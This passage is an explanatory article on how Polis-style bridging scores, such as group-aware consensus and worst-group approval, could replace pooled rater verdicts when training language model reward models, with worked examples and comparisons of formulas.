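# Polis-style bridging scores for combining diverse human feedback in language model training

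## Preference training, disagreeing raters and Polis

Developers of language models use human judgements to decide which of a model's answers training should make more likely. The raters who supply those judgements often disagree, so a developer has to combine their verdicts into one training target, which is the label, score or preferred answer that the model learns to match. The usual method pools all the verdicts. A bridging score is instead high for items that people approve of even though they disagree about other things. Polis, an online platform for public consultation, uses one such score. It groups participants by how they vote and gives the highest scores to statements that every group supports.

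### How preference training works

A newly built language model predicts the next word of a text. Preference training adjusts it to produce outputs that people, or an AI judge, prefer. The classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF with a team of 40 contractors to build InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in three steps.

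1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings: a second model that predicts how good people would judge an output to be.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. This step needed no new human labels.

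The method worked well enough that others adopted it. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had matched the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

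Raters today still mostly compare answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common interface, in which a rater sees two answers and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often reduce this rating to "A" or "B" before training. Professional workforces produce most of the data for the popular models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such data as ground truth, since raters work under instructions and time pressure, bring their own cultural context, and can reasonably disagree.

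### One scale of quality for everybody

To get from comparisons to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every answer a score $r$ and makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Lambert points out that only gaps matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In practice the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over all the comparisons.

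The formula has no term for the rater. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the underlying assumption that everyone shares one reward function and each choice reflects it with some noise. The formula therefore can't distinguish a rater who disagrees on principle from one who made a mistake.

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about whether a city should close its centre to cars. Answer A argues for closing it, answer B argues against, and 70 raters prefer A. The fitted gap is $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if all 100 raters had identical preferences and each picked A seven times in ten. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the different types of rater behind them, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

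A language model that only maximises the reward will give answer A every time. If the same 70 raters also agree on policing, school uniforms and immigration, the other 30 are outvoted on every question. Pooled data don't record that the same people were outvoted each time.

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting behaviour, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) includes this penalty in the training objective it describes. The penalty makes the result less extreme but doesn't fix it. Under that objective, the trained model's odds of giving A over B are its starting odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If the starting odds are even, a model trained with $\beta = 1$ gives A 70% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer A. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are roughly 4,800 to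 1 in favour of A.

The starting model's preference can also outweigh the raters'. If it favours A by 99 to 1, and 70 of the 100 raters prefer B, the trained model at $\beta = 1$ still gives A about 98% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where a minority opinion vanishes from the outputs.

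The loss is plainer with a third answer, C, which sets out the arguments for and against closing the centre. Both camps rank it second, and every rater finds it acceptable. The table assumes that each rater compares every pair.

| Answer | Rank among the 70 | Rank among the 30 | Comparisons won | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close the centre | 1st | 3rd | 70% | 0.58 |
| C: both cases | 2nd | 2nd | 50% | 0 |
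| B: keep it open | 3rd | 1st | 30% | −0.58 |

All 100 raters would accept C, and A still gets the top score.

Nobody chose that outcome, although majority rule is a defensible way to decide things. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the pooling of diverse raters as an implicit and rather opaque form of preference aggregation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the fitted score depends on who was sampled and on the loss function, so it is not a neutral "human preference". A view held by 70% of 40 contractors may be a minority view among a model's users. The same survey finds this problem in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

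Another remedy is to drop the shared scale. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person a separate reward function and tries to infer a new person's function from a few examples. This suits a personalised assistant, but it leaves open what a model should do when one answer has to serve everybody.

### Written principles and an AI judge

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and an AI judge can replace many of them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method in which people write a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a language model applies them.

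The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. The developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. The second stage resembles RLHF, except that an AI judge compares the responses. The judge receives a conversation, two candidate responses and one principle, formatted as a multiple-choice question. Under one of the 16 principles, the judge picks the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

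The judge outputs a pair of probabilities, say 0.8 for the first response and 0.2 for the second, which serve directly as training targets for the reward model. Bai and colleagues got much better results from these fractions than from rounding each verdict to 0 or 1. When they had the judge reason in writing first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and they had to clamp them between 0.4 and 0.6. The AI judge supplied 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, but human raters still supplied 135,296 about helpfulness.

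Constitutional AI replaces a great many individual verdicts on harm with sixteen principles, which moves much of the disagreement to the choice of principles. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and they recommend that "a larger set of stakeholders" redevelop them. Conitzer and colleagues take up this point and ask how to combine diverse preferences into a representative constitution.

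### Polis

Polis was built for a similar problem in politics, where a government wants to know what many people with different opinions have in common. Colin Megill, Christopher Small and Michael Bjorkegren founded it, and development began in 2012. Participedia, an online library of public participation cases, traces the design to communication problems in the 2009–2010 protests in Iran and Occupy Wall Street in 2011. The creators released the code as open source in 2016, after requests from Taiwan's government.

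*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes a consultation in which an organiser writes a short prompt and may add a few opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and respond with "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Anyone who finds a view missing can submit a new statement, ideally a single opinion in a sentence or so, which the software then shows to others for voting. Moderators can remove statements that are abusive or off topic. Participants cannot reply to one another, which leaves little room to quarrel or derail the discussion.

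Polis records the votes in a vote matrix, a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. The software uses this table to find opinion groups, which are sets of people who vote alike, and to compute a score called group-aware consensus (GAC), which is highest when all the groups tend to agree. It doesn't use the content of the statements. Small and colleagues note that people could just as well vote on pictures, audio or video, and the same reasoning applies to language model outputs.

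Polis had its first large test in national policy in Taiwan. Civic technologists from a community called g0v ("gov zero") brought it into vTaiwan, a public process for drafting regulation that began after the student-led Sunflower Movement. In 2015, vTaiwan used Polis for a consultation on how the country should treat the ride-hailing company Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the removal of participants who had cast fewer than seven votes, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained.

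The participants fell into two groups, one for Uber and one against, but both supported fair regulation, passenger safety and compulsory liability insurance for drivers. Responses depended a good deal on wording. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. A fixed questionnaire might have included only the claim about manners.

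This account comes from the people who built Polis. The organisers recruited through stakeholder groups and Facebook advertising, so the participants were not a random sample of Taiwan's population. Polis has since spread widely, and *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) reports thousands of conversations tied to policy making.

### What bridging means

The word "bridging" in this sense comes from work on social media. Ovadya (2022) writes in *Bridging-Based Ranking* that most platforms rank posts by how likely they are to hold attention, which tends to reward divisive posts. He proposes ranking content by whether it leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences. In his simplest illustration, users from two parties react to four posts, and the post both parties like ranks first while the most divisive one ranks last. Ovadya names Polis in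 Taiwan as a promising example from outside social media.

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define the goal as increasing "mutual understanding and trust across divides", which makes room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. The goal does not include making everyone believe the same thing. By this definition, a system is bridging to the extent that it causes understanding and trust to increase, which no one can determine from a table of votes.

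Bridging scores use a proxy for bridging that Ovadya and Thorburn call "diverse approval", meaning that people who would normally disagree both approve of an item. They caution that evidence for its validity is limited. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) use the term "bridging hypothesis" for the same assumption, that a statement is representative if otherwise dissimilar people endorse it. They find it in Polis, the opinion platform Remesh, and Community Notes, which attaches user-written context to posts on X (formerly Twitter). Because a bridging score used in training measures only diverse approval, a model trained on it may produce answers that opposed groups both accept without increasing trust between the groups.

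Diverse approval would reverse the result in the car-free city example. If the 100 raters voted "agree" or "disagree" on each answer according to their views in the table, the 70 would approve A and C, and the 30 would approve B and C. C would rank first because it is the only answer both groups approve, whatever the size of the majority.

### Where a bridging score could enter training

Developers could use a bridging score to choose principles. Raters propose principles for the model and vote on them, the highest-scoring ones become the constitution, and an AI judge applies them as before. Anthropic tried a version of this in 2023, called Collective Constitutional AI. This method is close to what Polis already does, because principles are short statements and there are few of them. Forty raters voting on 16 principles would fill the whole vote matrix with 640 votes. The method's weak point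 is that the judge has to interpret the principles. Two groups may agree that a model should be respectful but disagree about whether a particular answer is, and the judge's interpretation decides the matter without input from either group.

The alternative is to have raters vote on the outputs themselves. The bridging score of each output, or the difference between two scores, would then replace the pooled verdict as the reward model's training target. Ovadya and Thorburn list a machine learning model's reward function as one possible use of such a signal, and Constitutional AI showed that a reward model can learn from fractional targets. Raters would judge the actual answer without having to interpret a rule. But the vote matrix would be enormous. InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts, with only two outputs each, would make 66,000 columns, and the same 40 raters would have to cast 2.64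 million votes to fill them.

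## From a vote matrix to opinion groups and consensus scores

Polis does not need a full vote matrix. The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* notes that many participants never see many of the statements (the Project is the non-profit organisation behind Polis). The software first fills in the missing votes with guesses, draws a map of the participants and uses it to divide them into opinion groups. It then counts how many participants in each group agreed with each statement, using only the votes people actually cast.

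Polis's code differs in several places from the method that Small and colleagues describe, and two sources help identify the differences. *Deep analysis of Python-Clojure discrepancies and fix plan*, which Polis's developers wrote with an AI coding tool, lists the steps that the original code, written in Clojure, performs in order. Polis Community's *API Reference* documents Red Dwarf, a separate Python reimplementation intended to reproduce Polis's results.

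### Coding the votes

Polis records "agree" as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. A cell stays empty if the rater never responded.

Coding a pass as 0 places it halfway between agreement and disagreement. But a rater may pass because they are undecided, do not understand the statement, or have no interest in the subject, and the matrix contains the same 0 in all three cases.

Anyone who works with raw Polis data should check the signs of the votes. Polis's database stores "agree" as −1 and "disagree" as +1, according to *Deep analysis of Python-Clojure discrepancies and fix plan*, and Polis's newer Python code reverses the signs when it reads the votes. A developer who forgot to reverse them would still find the same groups, because reversing every sign only mirrors the map, but the consensus score would favour the statements that every group rejects.

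### Leaving out raters with few votes

Polis does not assign raters to a group if they have cast fewer than seven votes. Most of the entries in such a rater's row would be guesses, and Small and colleagues explain that these raters would clump together in the centre of the map. They describe the threshold as somewhat arbitrary and tuned by experience. The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* calls it a "magic number" and adds that the limit is sometimes stricter.

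The paper presents this step as part of preparing the matrix, but the software runs it after filling the gaps and drawing the map. A rater with three votes therefore still affects the map's axes and the averages used to fill the gaps, but belongs to no group. Because the consensus score counts votes group by group, it leaves out that rater's votes. A developer who assigns outputs to paid raters can avoid this by giving each rater at least seven outputs to vote on.

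To be placed in an opinion group, a rater normally needs seven votes, or a vote on every statement if there are fewer than seven, as the developer jucor (2026) notes in a change to the Python version of Polis. If fewer than 15 raters qualify, the code also admits the most active of the rest. Before jucor's change, the Python version used a threshold that rose with the number of statements and reached 8.8 votes in a consultation with 314 statements. The Python version would therefore have left out a rater with eight votes, even though the other version would have placed them in a group.

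### Filling the empty cells

Polis fills each empty cell with the mean of the votes in its column. If $v_{ij}$ is the vote of rater $i$ on statement $j$, and $\bar v_j$ is the mean of all the votes cast on that statement, the completed matrix is

$$\tilde v_{ij} = \begin{cases} v_{ij} & \text{if rater } i \text{ responded to statement } j \\ \bar v_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose ten raters respond to a statement. Six agree, two disagree and two pass, so the mean is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Every rater who did not respond gets 0.4 for that statement.

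This form of imputation assumes that raters who did not vote on a statement would have voted, on average, like those who did. It uses no other information about them, so a rater who has rejected ten similar statements gets the same 0.4 as one who has supported all ten. Small and colleagues call column means a common method but concede that their treatment of missing data is "somewhat ad hoc".

The software then subtracts the column's mean from every cell, so that 0 stands for the average response. The table shows the result for each type of response in the example. Its last column shows how that response counts in the second stage, when Polis calculates approval rates.

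| Response | Code | After subtracting the mean of 0.4 | Effect on the group's approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | +1 | +0.6 | Counts as a response and as an approval |
| Pass | 0 | −0.4 | Counts as a response only |
| Disagree | −1 | −1.4 | Counts as a response only |
| None | empty | 0 | Does not count |

A pass on a popular statement moves a rater towards the people who disagree with it, and a pass on an unpopular one moves a rater towards its supporters. A pass has the same effect on the map as no response only when the statement's column mean is exactly 0.

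### Drawing the map

With 98 statements, as in the Uber consultation, each rater has 98 numbers. Polis uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce them to two. PCA finds the direction along which the raters differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most. A rater's positions along these two directions are coordinates on a flat map, where raters who vote alike land close together.

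In symbols, let $x_i$ be the row of rater $i$ after the subtraction. The first component is the list of weights $w_1$, one weight per statement, that solves

$$\max_{w_1} \sum_i (x_i \cdot w_1)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w_1 \rVert = 1$$

The rater's first coordinate is $x_i \cdot w_1$, a weighted sum of that rater's responses. Statements that split the raters along the main line of conflict get large weights, positive or negative, and the others get weights near zero. The second coordinate works the same way.

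PCA treats the largest differences in votes as the most important. If everyone votes either "agree" or "disagree" and a share $p$ agrees, the variance of the column is $4p(1-p)$. This is 1 for an even split and 0.36 for a 90–10 split, so statements with broad support have less influence on the map. Ten near-identical statements about one issue also pull the first axis towards that issue, and Small and colleagues report that duplicates become more common as a consultation grows.

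Two dimensions can also be too few. In the Uber consultation, the first component captured 22% of the variance and separated supporters of Uber from opponents. The second captured 6.2% and seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation. The map therefore left out about 72% of the variation in the votes. Some of that was probably noise, but two raters who differ only along a third line of conflict will appear close together on such a map. This matters for language model outputs, which may range from medical advice to jokes. If raters split one way over medicine and another way over humour, describing them takes more than one or two axes.

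Polis makes one correction before it looks for groups. The guesses become 0 after the subtraction, so a rater with few votes sits near the centre whatever those votes were. The software moves every rater outwards by the factor

$$\sqrt{C / C_i}$$

where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_i$ the number on which rater $i$ voted. A rater who voted on all 98 statements stays put, and one who voted on seven moves 3.7 times as far from the centre. The correction assumes that the missing votes would have pointed in the same direction as the existing ones. Small and colleagues tried the factor without the square root and found that it relied too heavily on people's first few votes. Even with the root, the factor becomes extreme in a very large matrix. A rater with seven votes among the 66,000 outputs of the InstructGPT example would move 97 times as far out.

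The paper also reports a bug in this correction. The code counted statements that moderators had removed as though everyone had voted on them, which pushed the factor towards 1 in heavily moderated consultations. This probably happened because Polis keeps a removed statement's column and sets every entry in it to 0, which is also the code for a pass.

### Dividing the raters into groups

Polis divides the map with k-means, an algorithm that needs to know the number of groups, $k$, in advance. It starts with $k$ provisional centres and assigns each rater to the nearest. It then moves each centre to the average position of its raters, assigns everyone again, and repeats until nothing changes. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

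$$\sum_{g=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in g} \lVert z_i - \mu_g \rVert^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the position of rater $i$ on the map and $\mu_g$ is the centre of group $g$. The procedure finds a good division but not always the best one, and the result can depend on where the centres start.

The software runs k-means twice. The first run sorts the raters into up to 100 small clusters, mainly so the live display has less data to load. The second run combines these clusters into opinion groups.

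K-means works well when each group forms a compact, roughly round cloud, but badly when groups are long or curved. It also has no category for people who are between groups or belong to none. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that newer methods can find patterns that k-means can't, but defends using k-means because its results are "relatively predictable and easy to interpret".

Polis chooses the number of groups by trying two, three, four and five and comparing their silhouette scores. A rater's silhouette compares $a_i$, the rater's average distance on the map to the other members of their own group, with $b_i$, their average distance to the members of the nearest other group.

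$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

A rater who is on average 1 unit from their own group and 4 units from the next has a silhouette of 0.75. A value near 0 means the rater is on the border between groups, and a negative value means another group would fit better. Polis picks the number of groups with the best overall silhouette. During a live consultation, a new number has to score best four times in a row before the display changes, which stops groups from appearing and vanishing every few votes. A developer who processes all the feedback in one batch doesn't need this rule.

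The silhouette score needs at least two groups to compare, so Polis reports at least two opinion groups even if the raters broadly agree. In that case, the groups divide raters with similar views, and approval across groups adds little information beyond overall approval. A developer should check the silhouette score and the map before treating the groups as real camps.

The consensus score doesn't require these techniques. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* states that there is no one "right way" to detect groups and suggests that responses to a few hand-picked statements could define them instead. Red Dwarf offers alternatives to both PCA and k-means. The choice matters a good deal because the same votes can produce a high or low score depending on how participants are grouped.

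### From group votes to a consensus score

The second stage uses only real votes. For each statement and each group $g$, Polis counts the "agree" votes, $A_g$, and all the responses, $R_g$, and estimates the group's approval rate as

$$\hat p_g = \frac{A_g + 1}{R_g + 2}$$

The additions, known as pseudocounts, have the same effect as giving every group two imaginary responses, one of which is an approval. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives three reasons for using them: they set the estimate to one half when a group has not voted, prevent division by zero, and smooth the estimates when votes are few. For example, one approval out of one response gives 0.67 rather than 1, while 100 out of 100 gives 0.99.

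Group-aware consensus, which the documentation calls group informed consensus, is the product of these estimates over all the groups:

$$\text{GAC} = \prod_{g} \hat p_g$$

The product, GAC, estimates the probability that raters drawn at random, one from each group, would all agree with the statement.

Suppose ten raters have voted on many outputs, and those votes place seven of them in group A and three in group B. All ten then vote on two new outputs, P and Q. P is approved by all seven raters in group A and none in group B. Q is approved by four raters in group A and two in group B.

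| Output | Group A (7 raters) | Group B (3 raters) | Total approval | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 approve: 8/9 = 0.889 | 0 approve: 1/5 = 0.200 | 70% | 0.178 |
| Q | 4 approve: 5/9 = 0.556 | 2 approve: 3/5 = 0.600 | 60% | 0.333 |

P has higher total approval, but Q's GAC score is almost twice P's. Training on total approval would therefore teach a model to prefer P, while training on GAC would teach it to prefer Q. Q is not necessarily the better answer, since four of the ten raters did not approve it and support for it was lukewarm at best in both groups.

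In an example this small, one vote can change the ranking. If one rater in group B had approved P, P's GAC would have doubled to 0.356 and P would have ranked above Q. One more approval of Q in group A would have raised Q's score only from 0.333 to 0.400. Apart from the pseudocounts, the score isn't weighted by group size, so a person in a small group has more influence than a person in a large one. Small and colleagues warn that Polis needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements, so ten raters would be far too few.

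The Computational Democracy Project intends part of this effect. Its documentation explains that one small group, united against a statement, can keep the score low even if every other group supports it unanimously. A statement with 70–80% support in every group is more likely to do well than one that relies on support from a few large groups. But the pseudocounts weaken the veto of a very small group. A group of three raters who all reject an output multiplies its score by 0.2, while a group of thirty multiplies it by 0.031. If group A had 70 raters and group B had 30, voting in the same proportions as before, P's score would fall from 0.178 to 0.031, and Q's would rise from 0.333 to 0.374.

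*The Structure of Bridging*, by Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, defines the Polis score without the pseudocounts to compare it with other bridging formulas. P then scores 0 and Q scores 0.381. The ranking is the same here, but the plain product cannot rank two outputs if each is unanimously rejected by at least one group, since both score 0. The pseudocounts avoid such ties, but they can favor an output that one group has not seen. An output that all seven raters in group A approve and nobody in group B has seen scores 8/9 × 1/2 = 0.444, which is higher than the score for Q, even though Q has real support in both groups.

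Multiplying also makes scores shrink as the number of groups grows. Without the pseudocounts, an output with 75% approval in every group scores 0.56 with two groups and 0.24 with five. This isn't a problem within one consultation, because every statement has the same number of groups. But a developer who calculates GAC separately for several batches of feedback, and then trains one reward model on all of them, would be mixing different scales if the batches had different numbers of groups.

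### Passes in the score

The total $R_g$ includes passes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments* defines it as the number of people in the group who vote on the statement, and lists "pass" among the possible votes. Red Dwarf counts the same way. A pass therefore counts the same as a "disagree" in the approval rate, although on the map it lies halfway between "agree" and "disagree".

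Four of the ten raters did not approve Q, and its GAC is 0.333 whether they disagreed or passed. If the four had not responded at all, the estimates would have been 5/6 for group A and 3/4 for group B, and the GAC would have been 0.625. A developer has to decide in advance whether a button labelled "skip" or "not sure" records a pass or leaves the cell empty, because leaving it empty can nearly double a score.

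The Polis rule is defensible because GAC is meant to find approval, and a statement that most people pass on has not won it. But a developer cannot tell from a low score whether a group opposed an output or had no opinion about it. Red Dwarf also multiplies the groups' rates of disagreement, and developers can use that product alongside GAC to distinguish the two cases.

### The other "consensus" in Polis

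Polis also outputs a second list of consensus statements, which ignores the opinion groups and which a developer could easily confuse with a ranking by GAC. According to Polis Community, the calculation treats all raters as one group, including those with too few votes to be assigned to one of the opinion groups. A statement qualifies if its smoothed approval rate exceeds one half and a significance test at the 90% level supports this. The software ranks the qualifying statements by the approval rate multiplied by the test statistic and keeps up to five. It makes a similar list of statements that people reject.

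For $A$ approvals among $R$ responses, the test statistic in the Polis code is

$$2\sqrt{R+1}\left(\frac{A+1}{R+1} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

and it has to exceed about 1.28. P, with seven approvals out of ten, reaches 1.51 and would make the list. Q, with six, reaches 0.90 and would not. A developer who took training targets from this list would reward P, the output that group B rejected unanimously.

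### Statements that typify a group

K-means returns groups without names. To show what each group stands for, Polis calculates how strongly a statement sets it apart from everyone else. The measure, called representativeness, is a ratio:

$$\text{Representativeness} = \frac{\text{estimated rate of a given vote inside the group}}{\text{estimated rate of the same vote among all other raters}}$$

Polis calculates this ratio for "agree" and for "disagree", with the same pseudocounts as before. For approval of P, group A's ratio is 0.889/0.200, or 4.4. If the three raters in group B voted "disagree", their ratio for disagreement is 0.800/0.111, or 7.2. P therefore typifies both groups, A through approval and B through disagreement. The ratios for approval of Q are 0.93 in group A and 1.08 in group B, so approval of Q does little to distinguish the groups.

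A large ratio may come from only a few votes, so the paper describes multiplying it by a statistic from a test of whether the two rates differ. The code multiplies four numbers: the ratio, that statistic, the vote's rate inside the group, and a second test statistic for whether that rate exceeds one half. The selection of statements also differs. According to Small and colleagues, Polis first looks for statements that a group typically agrees with, and uses disagreements only if it finds none. Red Dwarf picks up to five statements per group and can mix the two kinds, with agreements first.

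In the Uber consultation, the statements typical of the anti-Uber group concerned public safety, lax regulation and unfair competition with taxi companies. Those typical of the pro-Uber group praised Uber's service and said its drivers drove more safely. Both sets of statements make sense as political positions, which is some evidence that the algorithm had found real groups.

Representativeness is not used to calculate GAC, but developers who train with GAC can use it to check the groups by reading the outputs most typical of each one. If one group's typical outputs are long and formal and the other's are short and chatty, the raters have divided over style, and a high GAC score means only that an answer suits both groups' style preferences.

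## Choosing a bridging formula

A developer building a bridging score must decide which groups of raters to compare and how to combine their approval rates into one number. Polis identifies groups from how people vote and multiplies their approval rates. The opinion platform Remesh usually starts from groups the organiser names in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and takes the lowest rate. Blair and colleagues propose scores that need no fixed groups. Community Notes on X replaces groups with a scale of viewpoints, which its algorithm estimates from the ratings.

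The formulas below use plain approval rates, without Polis's pseudocounts, unless the text mentions them.

### Multiplying the rates or taking the lowest

If $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the approval rates of an item in $k$ groups, the two simplest formulas are

$$\text{GAC} = \prod_{g=1}^{k} p_g \qquad\qquad \text{worst-group score} = \min_{g}\, p_g$$

In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) call ranking by the worst-group score "max-min agreement". They used it on Remesh with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. A language model then condensed the best statements into joint demands, and every demand won at least 84% approval from each side. This case study had no comparison group, so it does not show that another formula would have done worse.

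The worst-group score is easy to explain to the public because a score of 0.6 means at least 60% of every group approves. A GAC of 0.36 is harder to interpret, since it could come from 60% approval in both of two groups, or from 36% in one and 100% in the other. But the worst-group score depends only on the group with the lowest approval. If half of group A approves an output, raising group B's approval from 50% to 95% leaves the worst-group score at 0.5, while GAC rises from 0.25 to 0.475.

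The formulas also differ in what counts as an even spread of support. Blair and colleagues give an example in which 100 raters are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of the 100 approve an item. The table shows four ways to divide the 60 approvals between the two groups.

| Approvals in the group of 70 | Approvals in the group of 30 | Approval rates | GAC | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
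| 50 | 10 | 71% and 33% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 42 | 18 | 60% and 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 35 | 25 | 50% and 83% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 30 | 43% and 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The worst-group score is highest when both groups approve at the same rate, which Blair and colleagues call proportionality. GAC is highest when both groups supply the same number of approvers. With fixed group sizes, GAC is proportional to the number of pairs of approvers with one from each group, a property Blair and colleagues call connectivity. The last row has 30 × 30 = 900 such pairs, and the second has 42 × 18 = 756.

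In the larger group, 40 of the 70 raters do not approve the item in the last row, yet GAC ranks it above an item that has a clear majority in both groups. A developer who wants outputs that every group finds acceptable should prefer the worst-group score here. GAC suits a developer who values each agreement between members of opposed groups, even when most of the larger group does not approve the item.

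With two groups, the choice of formula may change few rankings. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) used four Polis datasets, one from the Uber consultation in Taiwan and three on Austrian climate policy. Each had two main opinion groups, and the worst-group score closely tracked the product. They preferred the worst-group score because it reflects shared endorsement more clearly.

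They also compared a third formula, $p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$, which is high whenever both groups tend to respond in the same way. It is unsuitable as a reward because it is also high when both groups reject an output. An output that only 10% of each group approves would score 0.82.

Dong and colleagues' result does not cover larger numbers of groups, where the product can hide low approval in one group. An output with 90% approval in four groups and 50% in a fifth has a GAC of 0.33, the same as an output with 80% approval in all five. Their worst-group scores are 0.5 and 0.8, respectively.

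### The number and size of the groups

GAC scores are not comparable between prompts with different numbers of groups, because the product shrinks as groups are added. If 80% of each group approves an output, GAC is 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

Taking a root corrects this. If there are $k$ groups, the developer replaces the product with

$$\left(\prod_{g=1}^{k} p_g\right)^{1/k}$$

which is the geometric mean of the approval rates. It is 0.8 in both cases. The root never changes the order of outputs that share the same groups, so a developer who only ranks the answers to one prompt can do without it.

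Taking the root does not remove the effect of the pseudocounts, which pull estimates further towards one half in smaller groups. Suppose 30 raters all approve an output. In two groups of 15, each group's estimate is 16/17 and the corrected score is 0.94. In five groups of six, each estimate is 7/8 and the corrected score is 0.875.

The number of groups varies in practice. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) lists the number of groups that Polis reported in 114 consultations. It was two in 85 of them, three in 20, four in six and five in three. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive. When Gelauff regrouped the raters using only the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 consultations he could compare, and it rose in 33 of those. The same votes can therefore produce GAC scores on different scales, depending on when and how the software forms the groups.

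The worst-group score has a milder version of this problem. With exact approval rates, it would be 0.8 in both cases above, but developers estimate the rates from samples, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If the true approval rate is 80% in every group and ten raters from each group vote, the worst-group score averages about 0.73 with two groups and 0.65 with five.

Konya and colleagues faced this problem because they divided participants by age, gender, religiosity and other traits. With so many groups, one low estimate could exclude a statement that bridged the main conflict. The estimate might also be wrong, since Remesh predicts most of the votes. They therefore added a second list of statements based on the Community Notes method.

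Group sizes also affect GAC. Blair and colleagues consider an item with 30 approvers in each of two groups. If the groups have 70 and 30 members, GAC is 3/7 × 1, or 0.43. If they have 50 each, it is 3/5 × 3/5, or 0.36. The only difference is that the 40 people who do not approve all belong to the larger group in the first case and are split evenly between the groups in the second.

It is not obvious which case should score higher. Rejection may count for more when it comes from both sides, as GAC implies. Research on veto rights supports the opposite view, that a large, united group of dissatisfied people should be able to block a proposal. The choice doesn't affect the ranking within one fixed set of groups, but it matters when comparing scores across different groupings, as Blair and colleagues need to do.

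### Averaging over every split

Their main objection to both Polis and Remesh is that each relies on a single division of the raters, which can miss other conflicts.

Suppose 80 raters divide evenly over medical advice and evenly over jokes, with 20 raters in each combination of views. Their earlier votes on two medical answers split along the medical divide, and their votes on two jokes split along the humour divide. Output S is then approved by all 40 raters on one side of the medical dispute and only by them, while output T is approved by half the raters in every combination. If the clustering separates the raters by humour alone, both outputs have 50% approval in each group, so they get the same GAC and the same worst-group score. Polis's two-dimensional map would probably show both conflicts in this example, but it has no dimension for a third.

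Blair and colleagues instead let every item define a split of its own. For any item $y$, one group consists of the raters who approve $y$ and the other of those who do not. The score of an item $x$ is its average over all these splits:

$$B(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} b\left(p_{x|y},\; p_{x|\text{not } y};\; w_y\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of items, $p_{x|y}$ is the approval rate of $x$ among the raters who approve $y$, $p_{x|\text{not } y}$ is the approval rate of $x$ among the raters who don't, and $w_y$ is the share of raters who approve $y$. The function $b$ can be any formula that combines two approval rates.

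If $b$ is the worst-group score, output S scores 0 on the two medical splits and 0.5 on the two humour splits, for an average of 0.25. Output T scores 0.5 on all four. Averaging over the splits therefore ranks T above S without any clustering.

Blair and colleagues prove that a score has this form if, and only if, it satisfies three axioms:

- **Additivity:** if the items come in two batches, the score over all of them is the average of the scores from each batch, weighted by the number of items.
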